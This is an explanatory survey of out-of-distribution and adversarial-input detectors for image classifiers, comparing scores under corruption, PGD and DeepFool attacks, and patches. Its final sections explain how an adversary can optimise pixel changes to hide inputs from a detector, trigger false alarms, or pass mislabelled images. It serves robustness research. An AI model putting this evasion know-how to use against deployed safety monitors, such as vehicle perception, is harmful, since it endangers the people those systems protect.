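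Li and colleagues doubt that adjustments of this kind can solve the problem. When they let a Mahalanobis detector use the unfamiliar images to pick its most useful feature directions, AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that worked best for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others. No choice of distance helps if the network gives familiar and unfamiliar images the same features. When they trained a network only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, the Mahalanobis AUROC for dogs was 53.7, barely better than chance.

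A detector can also do without the Gaussian assumption. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) divides each training image's feature vector *h* by its length and stores the result, *z* = *h*/‖*h*‖. It normalizes a new input's features in the same way and computes the score *s*(*x*) = −‖*z* − *z*₍*ₖ*₎‖, where *z*₍*ₖ*₎ is the *k*-th nearest stored vector. The premise is that a familiar input has at least *k* training images whose features point in nearly the same direction.

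Dividing a feature vector by its length discards its magnitude. The vectors (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become (0.6, 0.8), so the detector cannot detect a tenfold increase in the features. This matters for the ReLU problem because if the logits grow without limit, the features that produce them must grow too, and plain Mahalanobis distance grows with them. The distance between two vectors of length one never exceeds 2, so a nearest-neighbour detector would flag such an input only if its features also pointed in an unusual direction.

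### Likelihood under a generative model

A generative model learns the distribution of whole images and needs no class labels. Some of these models assign each image a probability density *p*(*x*), and the detector's score is *s*(*x*) = log *p*(*x*). Unfamiliar images should have low density, a premise that seems almost true by definition.

Li and colleagues recount that several teams, including Eric Nalisnick and colleagues in 2019, reported that their models assigned higher likelihood to some unfamiliar images than to images from the training distribution. A detector using that score would accept the unfamiliar images and flag the familiar ones. In 2020, Polina Kirichenko and colleagues examined this failure in normalising flows, models that convert images to simple random noise through reversible steps. They linked it to coupling layers, the building blocks of many flows, and to the kinds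 of pattern these layers tend to learn.

Some of the trouble would remain even with a perfect model, because an input can have high density without being typical. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose a model draws each one independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The density is highest when all the numbers are zero, which is a blank image. The squared values of a typical sample add up to about 3,072, so its log density is lower by half of that, or about 1,536. The blank image would therefore score higher than practically every sample from the model, although the model would practically never produce it.

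Density under a model of the training data also isn't enough to determine how likely an input is to be unfamiliar. By Bayes' rule, that probability depends on *p*(*x*|OOD)/*p*(*x*), the density of *x* among unfamiliar inputs relative to its density among familiar ones, and the model supplies only the denominator. Li and colleagues give an example with a single number in place of an image. Familiar values have mean 0, unfamiliar ones have mean 2, and both have variance 1. Scoring each value by its true density among the familiar ones yields an AUROC of 85.5. A model that wrongly puts the mean far below zero would give lower values higher scores and reach 92.1, the best possible AUROC, because the unfamiliar values happen to be higher.

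Li and colleagues found the same conflict in real networks. They took a Mahalanobis detector, which is a simple generative model of features, and replaced its measured covariance step by step with a generic one. The model fitted the ImageNet features less and less well, but detection steadily improved. A diffusion transformer, a modern type of image generator, also failed badly as a detector.

Later work scores an input with two models, one of the training data and one of a general background that stands in for unfamiliar inputs. The score is the log of the ratio of their densities. Relative Mahalanobis distance applies the same idea to features. Ren and colleagues also tried the ratio with normalising flows fitted to the features of CIFAR-100 images. It raised AUROC from 76.10 to 78.34, still below the 81.01 that simple Gaussians achieved on the same task. The ratio works to the extent that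 the background model resembles the unfamiliar inputs.

### Combining features and logits

Virtual-logit matching combines evidence from the features and the logits. According to *In or Out?* (2023), it assumes that the meaningful features of familiar images occupy a space with relatively few dimensions, while unfamiliar images also have a component outside it. *ViM* (2022) multiplies the length of that component, the residual *r*, by a constant α to create the logit of an imaginary extra class, whose softmax probability is high when an input looks unfamiliar. Ranking inputs by that probability is equivalent to ranking them by *s*(*x*) = log Σ*ⱼ* exp(*zⱼ*) − α*r*, the energy minus a penalty for the residual.

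*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) defines the constant α as the average top logit of ID images divided by their average residual. If the average top logit is 8, an image with an average residual has a penalty of 8, so the clean photograph scores 8.00 − 8 = 0.00. With the same logits and twice the residual, it would score −8.00 and the extra class would have a probability of 0.9997. ViM can therefore flag an input with a large residual even when the classifier is confident. However, Li and colleagues found that ViM did not consistently beat plain softmax or Mahalanobis scores, since neither the logits nor the residual can separate familiar from unfamiliar images when their features coincide.

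Another approach changes the features before computing the energy. Gu, Qiao and Li (2025), in *Gradient Short-Circuit*, assume that an unfamiliar image's high top logit often comes from a few features that happen to be large. Their method sets to zero the 5% of features to which the top logit is most sensitive, then estimates the new logits without rerunning the rest of the network. The top logit should fall less for familiar images, because it depends on more features.

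Gu and colleagues used a DenseNet-101 classifier to compare their method with the main scores. The table gives the FPR95, averaged over six datasets of unfamiliar images.

| Score | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Trained on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 48.73% | 80.13% |
| ODIN | 24.57% | 58.14% |
| Energy | 26.55% | 68.45% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 31.42% | 55.37% |
| *k* nearest neighbours | 17.43% | 41.52% |
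| Gradient Short-Circuit | 7.91% | 23.15% |

The team ran this comparison to promote its own method, so the last row deserves more caution than the others. The ranking of the older scores also changed between datasets. Mahalanobis distance did worse than ODIN and energy on CIFAR-10 but better than both on CIFAR-100, although both tests used the same type of network and both datasets consist of small photographs of everyday things.

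## Do detectors flag degradation that nobody aimed at the model?

Detectors generally flag severe corruption more reliably than mild corruption, but a classifier can lose much of its accuracy before its confidence falls noticeably. Noise, fog, dirt on the lens and ageing sensors can therefore cause errors that a detector misses. Scores based on distance from the training data tend to react more strongly than the softmax score, but they can also react to damaged inputs that the classifier still labels correctly.

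### Corruption in measured doses

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced the standard test in 2019. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) describes their benchmark as having 15 types of corruption in four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital distortions such as JPEG compression), each at five severities. Also in 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues found that classifiers' probabilities became less trustworthy as such corruption grew, for each of the several methods they tested.

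Recordings from real cars rarely show the same moment with and without a fault. *DRIVE-C* (2026) notes that the widely used driving datasets do not systematically control the type or severity of degradation. It pairs clean clips of real driving with degraded copies, so any difference in a model's output must come from the degradation.

Experiments differ on whether a detector should flag a foggy picture of a known object. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* applies the highest corruption severity to both familiar and unfamiliar images, and still counts a corrupted image of a known class as in-distribution. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) treats the corrupted images as the ones to detect. A detector that responded only to fog would have an AUROC of 100 when separating foggy images from clean ones, but 50 when finding new classes among equally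 foggy images.

### How accuracy falls

*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) tested four object detectors on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. All four steadily lost accuracy as the images were degraded more severely. Corruptions from robustness research generally reduced accuracy more than distortions from research on how people judge image quality, which may leave the structure of objects intact. How bad an image looks is therefore only a rough guide to how many mistakes a model will make on it.

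Accuracy can also fall abruptly. *COD10K-C* (2026) tested models that outline camouflaged objects, and two of them got much worse between the third and fourth levels of blur. The paper suggests that this is where the models' texture features stop being useful. A detector whose score fell smoothly over the same range would give little warning of the drop.

In two other models in the test, confidence matched accuracy less closely on corrupted images. Expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's predicted probabilities and its observed accuracy, rose from 0.024 on clean images to 0.039 on corrupted ones for SINet-v2, but only from 0.029 to 0.035 for RobustCODLite, which has an extra output for uncertainty. Because these small gaps are averages over whole pictures, they may include a lot of easy background, which would hide larger errors around the object.

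### How the scores respond

*Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* found that on CIFAR-100-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR-100, the softmax score was high for both clean and corrupted images, whatever the intensity of the corruption. Other scores fell as the corruption grew, which made the corrupted images easier to separate from clean ones.

A detector called DMD did consistently well in this test, but it had been given examples of the corruption beforehand. In a separate test with Places365, a collection of scene photographs, DMD was the best detector when it could learn from examples of the shift and much worse when it could not. A defender facing a new kind of interference would have no examples for DMD to learn from.

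Bad weather and a strange object can appear on the road together. To study such combinations, *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) added fog to Lost & Found, a dataset of road scenes with unexpected obstacles. It reports that its own method performed strongly on standard benchmarks. *A Unified Benchmark for Out of Distribution Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems* used three weather transformations and four attacks. Detectors based on distance performed best overall, closely followed by those based on probability density, while methods that try to reconstruct the image were less reliable. This ranking pools weather with attacks, so it is weaker evidence about weather alone.

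*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) gives the clearest figures on how severity affects detection, though for reinforcement learning rather than vision. One detector's AUROC was 60.8 when the benchmark changed the dynamics of the model's environment by a factor labelled 0.10. It rose to 71.4 at 0.20, 82.6 at 0.40 and 92.7 at 0.80, so each doubling of the factor added 10 or 11 points.

The same benchmark measured how long detectors took to raise an alarm. A Mahalanobis detector took 108.9 steps on average, out of the 334 that remained after the change began. Its average delay ranged from zero to 266.6 steps, depending on the kind of anomaly. AUROC does not measure these delays, some of which may be too long for a moving car.

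*ICONIC-444* (2026) added noise at five strengths to photographs of falling objects and tested whether detectors could flag unfamiliar ones. Most results got worse as the noise increased, probably because noise makes familiar objects look unfamiliar too. But the nearest-neighbour detector improved at the two highest strengths when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training data. A threshold chosen at one noise level may therefore behave unpredictably at another.

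In driving scenes, even changes to single pixels, like those that appear as an image sensor ages, can noticeably alter a detector's performance. Leading detectors also have weaknesses under lens dirt, bad weather and motion blur, so choosing a newer score doesn't guarantee robustness to ordinary wear.

### Confidence averaged over many images

A classifier's confidence is more useful for judging a whole batch of images than for judging one. An engineer using a method called average thresholded confidence first measures the classifier's accuracy on labelled images. If accuracy is 90%, the engineer picks the confidence threshold that 90% of those images exceed. If 60% of a new, unlabelled batch exceed that threshold, the method predicts 60% accuracy on the batch.

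*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods of predicting a model's accuracy, many of them based on confidence, using 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets. Most methods did well on artificial corruptions, but they generally failed on natural changes, such as a different camera location or a new background. Earlier studies had mostly used artificial corruptions, which made the methods look more dependable than they are.

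The methods can succeed in this way even when the classifier is severely overconfident, because Yu and colleagues judged them by whether their predictions ranked performance correctly. Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 70% and then 40% as fog thickens, while average confidence falls from 95% to 93% and then 90%. Confidence ranks the three conditions perfectly, but in the thickest fog it still averages 90% when the classifier is wrong on 60% of images. A monitor checking a single image would have to detect a difference of a few points amid the normal variation between images.

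Guérin and colleagues suggest a definition that fits batches better, in which a set of images is OOD if the classifier's accuracy on it falls below a level the user chooses. They note that this could be used to detect a decline over consecutive inputs, but not to determine whether a single image is OOD. Collecting 300 frames at 30 frames per second also takes ten seconds, which may be fast enough for noticing a dirty lens but is too slow for emergency braking.

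### Are detectors answering the wrong question?

Li and colleagues believe that better scores alone will not solve these problems, because an input can have unusual features or an uncertain label without coming from a different distribution. Training a network only to separate known classes does not require it to learn how to distinguish these cases.

Corrupted images also create a conflict between robustness and detection. Engineers design networks and alter their training images so that noise or a shifted object will not change the prediction. The better this works, the less the prediction reveals about the corruption. A robust network should label a truck in light fog "truck" with high confidence, so an alarm triggered by low confidence should not go off. This is the correct result if the alarm is meant to detect the network's mistakes, but a failure if it is meant to detect fog.

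To estimate the best detection possible from a model's features, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images, whereas an ordinary detector never trains on the unfamiliar ones. Even with a very large vision model pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was more than five points short of perfect when the unfamiliar images were new ImageNet-like classes. The team calls this remaining error irreducible, which is too strong because a linear classifier can miss differences that a more flexible one would find. Still, the result suggests that larger models won't quickly remove the problem.

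Some of the usual detectors measure how much plausible versions of a network disagree. This disagreement shrinks as training data grows, even if the new data is nothing like the input being tested. For example, training on a million more images of trucks doesn't make a dog any more familiar to the network.

Another remedy is to add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly placed bottles and cans in that class, but not hamsters or mice, which were closer to the known classes. To use this remedy, an engineer would need to know roughly what the unfamiliar inputs will look like.

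Outlier exposure trains the network to be unsure about a large collection of unfamiliar images. In tests, it improved the detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes whose appearance had changed. Since corruption also changes appearance, outlier exposure could cause some of the mistakes that the monitor is supposed to catch.

### Counting the errors caught

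A detector that measures only how unusual an input is can still reduce errors. If unusual inputs produce more mistakes than ordinary ones, rejecting the most unusual inputs will remove a disproportionate share of the mistakes. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, used Mahalanobis distance to reject outputs from models that label every pixel of a road scene. This reduced the risk of error in the remaining outputs, but it also reduced coverage, the share of outputs the system keeps.

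Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and a detector rejects 200 outputs, of which 60 are wrong. The remaining 800 contain 40 errors, so the error rate falls from 10% to 5%. The system also loses 140 correct outputs. That loss may be acceptable for a car that can slow down safely but unacceptable for an aircraft that needs continuous guidance to land.

The trade-off improves as corruption becomes more harmful. Guérin and colleagues doubled, tripled and quadrupled the brightness of the CIFAR-10 images. The last column of the table, derived from their accuracy figures, shows what is lost by flagging every image at a given brightness.

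| Brightness factor | Classifier accuracy | Correct outputs lost per error stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 93.7% | 14.9 |
| 2 | 80.4% | 4.1 |
| 3 | 55.2% | 1.2 |
| 4 | 37.9% | 0.6 |

Flagging images as too bright is a fairly good way to catch wrong labels when the images are brightened by a factor of 4, but a poor way at a factor of 2. A detector that flagged every brightened image would still get a perfect OOD result at either level.

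In a broader test, Guérin and colleagues ran six monitors on 54 combinations of 27 unusual-image datasets and two types of network. The datasets covered new classes, brightness, blur, pixelation and adversarial attacks. They scored each monitor on how well it flagged unusual inputs and how well it caught the network's errors, and found that the scores for flagging unusual inputs could not identify the monitor that was best at catching errors. This is a serious objection to choosing a monitor from published OOD rankings, but not to using one that has been shown to catch errors.

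Yang and colleagues pointed out that the plain softmax score is strong at catching mistakes, even though it hardly changed under corruption on CIFAR-100-C. That insensitivity helps when the label is still right, because a more sensitive detector may flag the input anyway. The softmax score is hard to beat, but that doesn't make it good, since it can also stay high when the label is wrong.

Judging monitors by errors also suggests a way to improve them. Engineers usually fit a distance-based monitor to all the training images, including those the classifier gets wrong. If the classifier mistakes a truck for a car, that truck's features still help define what a normal truck looks like. Guérin and colleagues found that removing misclassified images before fitting produced better monitors.

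### From severe corruption to crude jamming

Fog can affect sensor data in ways similar to deliberate jamming. Sayyed, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Resilience and Security of Deep Neural Networks Against Intentional and Unintentional Perturbations*, say that both deliberate and accidental disturbances can cause covariate shift. When a disturbance makes inputs look nothing like the training data, they consider it extremely hard to adapt the network without further information, so detection becomes a reasonable option. Bright light that blinds a camera and noise that fills a frame are disturbances of this kind.

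The results on severe corruption suggest that distance-based detectors would flag badly jammed frames more often than the softmax score would. They also suggest that flagging every such frame would lose few correct outputs, because the model would seldom be right for good reasons. Weak interference is more like brightness at a factor of 2, where the image is unusual but many of the labels are still correct.

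However, the comparison is loose, because none of the 15 standard corruptions consists of the coloured bands or stripes that interference can leave in a frame. A detector trained on examples of fog or blur may have learned little about these patterns. Yu and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, since methods that worked on artificial corruptions generally failed on natural changes.

Complete saturation makes every frame the same white image, so a network and detector with fixed weights will give each one the same label and score. The detector might miss 30% of frames with ordinary corruption, but it will miss either all fully white frames or none. An engineer can find out which by testing a single image before the car leaves the factory.

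Fog usually thickens over minutes, whereas jamming can begin between two frames. Comparing each frame with the previous one could detect the sudden change even if neither frame looked strange alone. A monitor that averages over 300 frames would barely respond to a half-second burst. At 30 frames per second, the burst covers 15 frames, so average accuracy would fall by at most five percentage points even if the model got all of them wrong.

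Some monitors measure the condition of the camera directly. *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (2026) studies uncertainty caused by degradation of the camera signal in advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS). The paper lists hardware diagnostics, comparisons between sensors and signs of failure in the driving task as the traditional alternatives. A camera monitor could recognise heavy blur without deciding whether the scene is unfamiliar, but an engineer would still have to measure how much blur each vision model can tolerate.

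## Do detectors flag inputs altered to fool only the classifier?

The same detector can flag nearly every image altered by one attack and almost none altered by another, even when neither attack is designed to evade the detector. Confidence-based scores do worst against PGD, which tends to give the wrong label higher confidence than a right one usually gets. Mahalanobis distance has long looked like the best alternative because Lee and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a single score for both unfamiliar and attacked inputs.

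### One score for two problems

Lee and colleagues tested their score on four attacks against classifiers of small images. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step, *x′* = *x* + ε sign(∇*ₓ J*), where *J* is the classifier's loss, which grows as the output gets worse. The basic iterative method takes many smaller steps of the same kind, and differs from PGD mainly in its starting point. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The Carlini–Wagner attack optimises an objective that favours a wrong label.

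The full version of their detector gives each layer's distance its own weight. The weights come from a simple classifier trained on clean and attacked versions of 10% of the test images. When FGSM was the only attack used in training, AUROC on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 was 99.94 for FGSM, 98.91 for the iterative method, 93.90 for Carlini–Wagner and 78.06 for DeepFool. Training on DeepFool images raised the DeepFool figure to 91.57. The detector therefore generalised well to some new attacks, but its training always included examples of at least one attack.

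The examples used for tuning also affected how well the detector recognised unfamiliar objects. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the detector accepted 8.1% of house-number pictures when the team had tuned its formula's weights on samples of those pictures, and 58.1% when they had tuned the same formula on FGSM attack images. The difference was much smaller for some other datasets.

A rival detector in the same experiment combined an estimate of feature density with the largest softmax probability. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC against the iterative method was 96.80 when the detector was trained on that attack, but 3.10 when it was trained on FGSM alone. This is likely because FGSM's single step usually lowers confidence, so the detector learned to treat low confidence as a sign of an attack, whereas the iterative method's repeated steps raise confidence. The same kind of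 failure recurred in later work.

### Sixteen detectors and four attacks

Lorenz and colleagues tested 16 post-hoc detectors on four attacks aimed only at the classifier: FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and a version of PGD confined to a patch. For FGSM and PGD, the budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Against ResNet-50 on ImageNet, FGSM succeeded on 93.33% of images and the other attacks on more than 98%, so flagging an attacked image was nearly always correct. The table gives AUROC for six of the detectors on that network.

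| Score | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 70.45 | 4.08 | 60.76 | 22.21 |
| ODIN | 72.56 | 0.91 | 65.46 | 15.89 |
| Energy | 74.42 | 0.12 | 63.79 | 10.64 |
| *k* nearest neighbours | 68.43 | 55.74 | 58.09 | 48.40 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 73.33 | 95.23 | 65.11 | 50.99 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 52.93 | 99.95 | 49.18 | 89.98 |

No score in the table does well in every column. Lorenz and colleagues say the two Mahalanobis versions partly detect FGSM, PGD and patches, but energy did better than both on FGSM. Plain Mahalanobis distance was close to guessing on both FGSM and DeepFool. At the usual threshold, it accepted 0.05% of the PGD images, 51.74% of the patched ones and 93.19% of the DeepFool ones, the last being close to the 95% that a detector flagging 5% of images at random would accept.

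The extreme PGD results are also partly specific to ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 84.48 under PGD and accepted 47.81% of attacked images. The softmax score accepted 99.34% of attacked images at the usual threshold, although its AUROC of 43.62 suggests a milder failure. The effects may be weaker because CIFAR-10 images are smaller. A 224 by 224 colour image has 49 times as many pixel values, so an attack can combine many more small changes. The networks also differed, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

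### Why PGD raises confidence

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, *J* = −log *p*true, where *p*true is the softmax probability of the correct class. PGD changes the pixels to increase this loss. The predicted label flips once another class has a larger logit than the correct one, but the loss can keep growing long after that, so an attack with a fixed number of steps usually continues past the flip.

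The clean photograph has logits (8, 1, 0), and the first class is correct. The table shows an illustrative attack that lowers the correct logit and raises the second.

| Stage | Logits | Top probability | Energy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photograph | (8, 1, 0) | 0.999 | 8.00 | 0.001 |
| Tie between two classes | (4.5, 4.5, 0) | 0.497 | 5.20 | 0.70 |
| Wrong label | (1, 8, 0) | 0.999 | 8.00 | 7.00 |
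| Wrong label after more steps | (1, 12, 0) | 0.99998 | 12.00 | 11.00 |

The loss is only 0.70 when the label is about to flip. Its slope with respect to the wrong logit equals the wrong class's probability, which is about 0.001 for the clean photograph, 0.5 at the tie and nearly 1 afterwards. After the flip, each unit added to the wrong logit therefore adds almost a full unit to the loss. In the last row, the attacked image scores higher than the clean one on both confidence and energy, so a detector using either score would treat it as more familiar.

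In Lorenz and colleagues' results, the energy score wrongly ranks attacked images above clean ones more consistently than the softmax score does, probably because energy has no upper limit. An attack can raise the top probability only from 0.999 to 0.99998, a range that many clean photographs already reach, but it can raise energy from 8 to 12 and beyond what clean photographs normally reach. Energy's AUROC was 0.12%, meaning that a random attacked image had higher energy than a random clean one in 99.88% of pairs.

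ODIN fails similarly because the top logit's lead over the mean also grows. ViM's penalty for unusual features could cancel the rise in energy, but in this example it would have to grow from 8 to more than 12 for the attacked image to score below the clean one. ViM's AUROC under PGD was 5.16, so its penalty seldom grew enough.

The detector could also flag images with unusually high confidence, which would work against the PGD attack in the experiment. If an upper threshold on energy rejected the highest-scoring 2.5% of clean images, an AUROC of 0.12 guarantees that it would also flag at least 95% of the attacked ones. But an attack could stop sooner, at logits of (1, 8, 0). These are the clean photograph's logits in a different order, so the maximum softmax probability, energy and ODIN's temperature-scaled confidence are identical for the two images. No threshold on those values can separate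 them, although one label is right and the other wrong. An adversary who deliberately stops there is targeting the detector as well as the classifier.

### Why DeepFool behaves differently

DeepFool treats the boundary between two classes as flat and moves the image straight towards it, repeating the calculation until the label changes. The image ends up just across the boundary, close to the tie in the table above. Its top probability and energy are lower than the clean photograph's, which is the pattern that confidence-based detectors are designed to flag.

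The softmax score still reached an AUROC of only 60.76 on ImageNet because many clean ImageNet photographs also have low confidence. A near-tie is good evidence of an attack only if ordinary images rarely produce one. The score performed better when the attacked classifier was more accurate. Its AUROC against DeepFool was 86.85 on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 95.32%, and 65.92 on CIFAR-100, where accuracy was 77.19%. Accuracy on ImageNet was close to that on CIFAR-100.

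FGSM can end anywhere between these extremes because it takes only one step of fixed size. Confidence-based detectors did moderately well against it in every dataset. A developer who tested only FGSM could therefore conclude that the energy score offers some protection against attacks, even though a few more steps of the same kind would invert the score.

### What Mahalanobis distance picks up

Mahalanobis distance does not use the classifier's confidence, so raising the wrong class's logit doesn't automatically improve the score. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested this in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) by replacing the separate class centres with one Gaussian fitted to all the training features. The new score detected FGSM, basic iterative method, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner attacks about as well as the original. A detector that works without class information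 can't be detecting that the label is wrong, so it must be reacting to how unusual the features are.

The last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of the features, so the features must move substantially to make a logit much larger. Suppose two class centres are 6 units apart along the wide feature from the earlier example, which has a variance of 4. A DeepFool image halfway between them is 3 units from each centre, which adds 9/4 = 2.25 to its squared distance. About 13% of clean images would be at least that far from their own centre along this feature, so the attacked image would not stand out. If PGD pushes an image 20 units past the wrong centre along the same feature, it adds 400/4 = 100, and any sensible threshold would flag the image.

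An attack that moved an input's features exactly to the centre of the wrong class would get the best possible score. Mahalanobis distance therefore catches PGD because the attack pushes the features to unusual values. Lorenz and colleagues attribute the method's partial success to its use of the covariance, which fits this explanation because the covariance determines how unusual a given shift in the features is.

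The nearest-neighbour detector ignores the length of the feature vector, which may be why it managed only 55.74 under PGD.

The earlier layers help explain why Lee and colleagues did better against DeepFool. They found that scores from low-level features often separated DeepFool images from clean ones better than scores from the final features. A change just large enough to alter the label may still disturb the texture measurements in earlier layers. Lee and colleagues also trained on attacked images, which is another likely reason. On FGSM with CIFAR-10, their AUROC was 99.94, compared with 79.22 for the Mahalanobis detector that Lorenz and colleagues tested on a different network. A buyer who sees a "Mahalanobis detector" advertised with the 2018 figures should ask which layers it uses and which attacks it was trained on.

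Kamoi and Kobayashi's result also suggests a weakness in relative Mahalanobis distance, because the background term it subtracts is the quantity they found useful for detecting attacks. On ImageNet, the relative version accepted 37.47% of PGD images, against 0.05% for the plain version. But the subtraction can also help. On CIFAR-100, the relative version detected DeepFool images far better, with an AUROC of 80.96 against 52.53.

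### Visible patches

The patch attack changed a randomly placed square of 60 by 60 pixels on ImageNet pictures, about 7% of a 224 by 224 image. It did not limit how much each pixel could change, so a person could see the patch. Like PGD, the attack repeatedly increases the loss, so it can also raise confidence in the wrong label. The energy score's AUROC of 10.64 suggests that it usually did.

Mahalanobis distance did much better, scoring 89.98, but at the usual threshold it still accepted just over half of the patched images. The relative version accepted 90.78%. A patch that is obvious to a person can evidently leave the final features within the normal range.

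The CIFAR-10 patches were squares of 8 by 8 pixels, which cover a similar share of the picture. Softmax scored 74.68 on them, ahead of 69.86 for plain Mahalanobis distance. The patches fooled the classifier on only 68.06% of images, so many of the flagged images would have been labelled correctly. Neither the size of a patch nor its visibility is enough to predict which detector will flag it.

### Evidence from other models

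Lorenz and colleagues also attacked Swin-T, a transformer. The detection results reported for it are identical to those for a ResNet-18 on a smaller version of ImageNet, apparently because of a copying error, so they can't show whether transformers have the same inversion.

*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that several post-hoc scores, including ODIN, had a high FPR95 under attack on CIFAR-10. A nearest-neighbour method did well on clean images but lost much of its advantage under attack. A Mahalanobis score on features from a specially trained network performed best under attack, with an average AUROC of 90.23 and an FPR95 of 47.47%. These results broadly agree with the earlier ones, but the detectors had to separate CIFAR-10 from six unfamiliar datasets, which is a different task from separating attacked CIFAR-10 images from clean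 ones.

### Testing a batch of images

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical test for detecting attacks without training on examples of them. The test measures how much a batch of recent images differs from a pool of clean ones. It then shuffles all the images together and splits them at random many times, measuring the difference after each split. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it flags the batch if the original difference is larger than about 95% of those from the random splits.

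Earlier tests of this kind mainly compared the average position of the features, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. They needed many images per batch to work well. Zhou and colleagues found that one such test flagged 91.43% of attacked batches of 100 images, 78.21% with 50 images and 59.30% with 20.

USAD also compares how spread out the features are. For two independent images with features *h* and *h′*, it measures spread as *V* = E[ℓ(*h*, *h*)] − E[ℓ(*h*, *h′*)], where ℓ measures similarity and E is the average. For a single feature, with multiplication as ℓ, *V* is the variance. If half the clean values are −1 and half are 1, and the attacked values are split evenly between −3 and 3, the clean and attacked values both average zero, but *V* rises from 1 to 9. A decrease in spread would also count as a difference, so the test does not assume that attacked images are less confident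 or more scattered.

The other measurement is how much an image's features vary when random noise is added to the image. Zhou and colleagues expect the features of attacked images to vary more because these images tend to lie near decision boundaries. An image can be a small pixel change away from a boundary even when the classifier is highly confident, as it is after a PGD attack. For example, an image with logits (1, 12, 0) may need a change of only 4/255 per pixel to recover the correct label.

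With batches of ten images and a perturbation budget of 4/255, USAD flagged almost every attacked batch, and its detection rate was at least 24.8% higher than those of the earlier tests. The team reports that USAD also outperformed the alternatives at budgets down to 1/255 and when only 20% of the images in a batch were attacked, and that it withstood an attack designed to evade it.

Ten frames take a third of a second at 30 frames per second, so the delay could be acceptable in some vehicles. False alarms are a bigger problem. Testing separate batches of ten would mean 10,800 tests an hour, so a 5% false-alarm rate would produce 540 alarms an hour on clean video. A stricter threshold would reduce that number but miss more attacks. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that harmless changes can trigger the test, because it checks for any difference from the clean pool in the properties it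 measures.

Video may also break the guarantee on false alarms, which requires clean batches to come from the same distribution as the reference pool. Ten consecutive frames of one road are nearly identical and vary much less than a pool of varied scenes, so ordinary driving could look abnormal. An engineer would have to make the batches comparable to the pool, perhaps by spacing out the frames, which would lengthen the delay. Flagging a batch also doesn't identify which frames the adversary altered. If two of the ten were attacked, rejecting the whole batch would discard eight unaltered images.

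## What happens when the adversary also targets the detector?

An adversary who targets the detector as well as the classifier can push most undefended scores in either direction, often with changes too small to see. A detector usually computes its score from the same pixels as the classifier, using much of the same network. An attacker can use PGD to optimise any quantity if they can calculate how each pixel affects it, and this includes the detector's score.

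### Hiding, false alarms and confident mistakes

In a hiding attack, the adversary takes an input *x* that the detector should flag and looks for the change δ, within the budget ε, that maximises *s*(*x* + δ). In a false-alarm attack, the adversary takes an input that the detector should accept and minimises the same quantity. The adversary can also look for a δ that makes the classifier mislabel *x* + δ while *s*(*x* + δ) stays at or above the threshold τ.

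The table uses illustrative logits to show how each attack might change the energy score in a three-class network. The detector flags any input with an energy score below 5.

| Attack | Logits before | Logits after | Energy before | Energy after | Detector's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding an unfamiliar object | (2, 1.5, 1) | (9, 1, 0) | 2.68 | 9.00 | Accept |
| False alarm on a correct label | (8, 1, 0) | (3, 1, 0) | 8.00 | 3.17 | Flag |
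| Wrong label with a high score | (8, 1, 0) | (1, 8, 0) | 8.00 | 8.00 | Accept |

The false alarm does not change the predicted label, because the first logit is still the largest. The last row shows the earlier case, in which an attack only reorders the logits.

### The failure of ten early detectors

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers. The detectors were designed to catch attacked images, not unfamiliar objects, but several relied on assumptions that OOD detectors share, such as that attacked images have unusual features. Six did much worse than originally reported, even against attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector. All ten failed when the adversary knew the detector. Five made the attack no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple images.

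The table shows the average distortion an attack needed to succeed, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

| Detector | Images | Classifier alone | Classifier and detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for attacked images | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate detection network | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network reading the classifier's inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
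| Density of the features | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |

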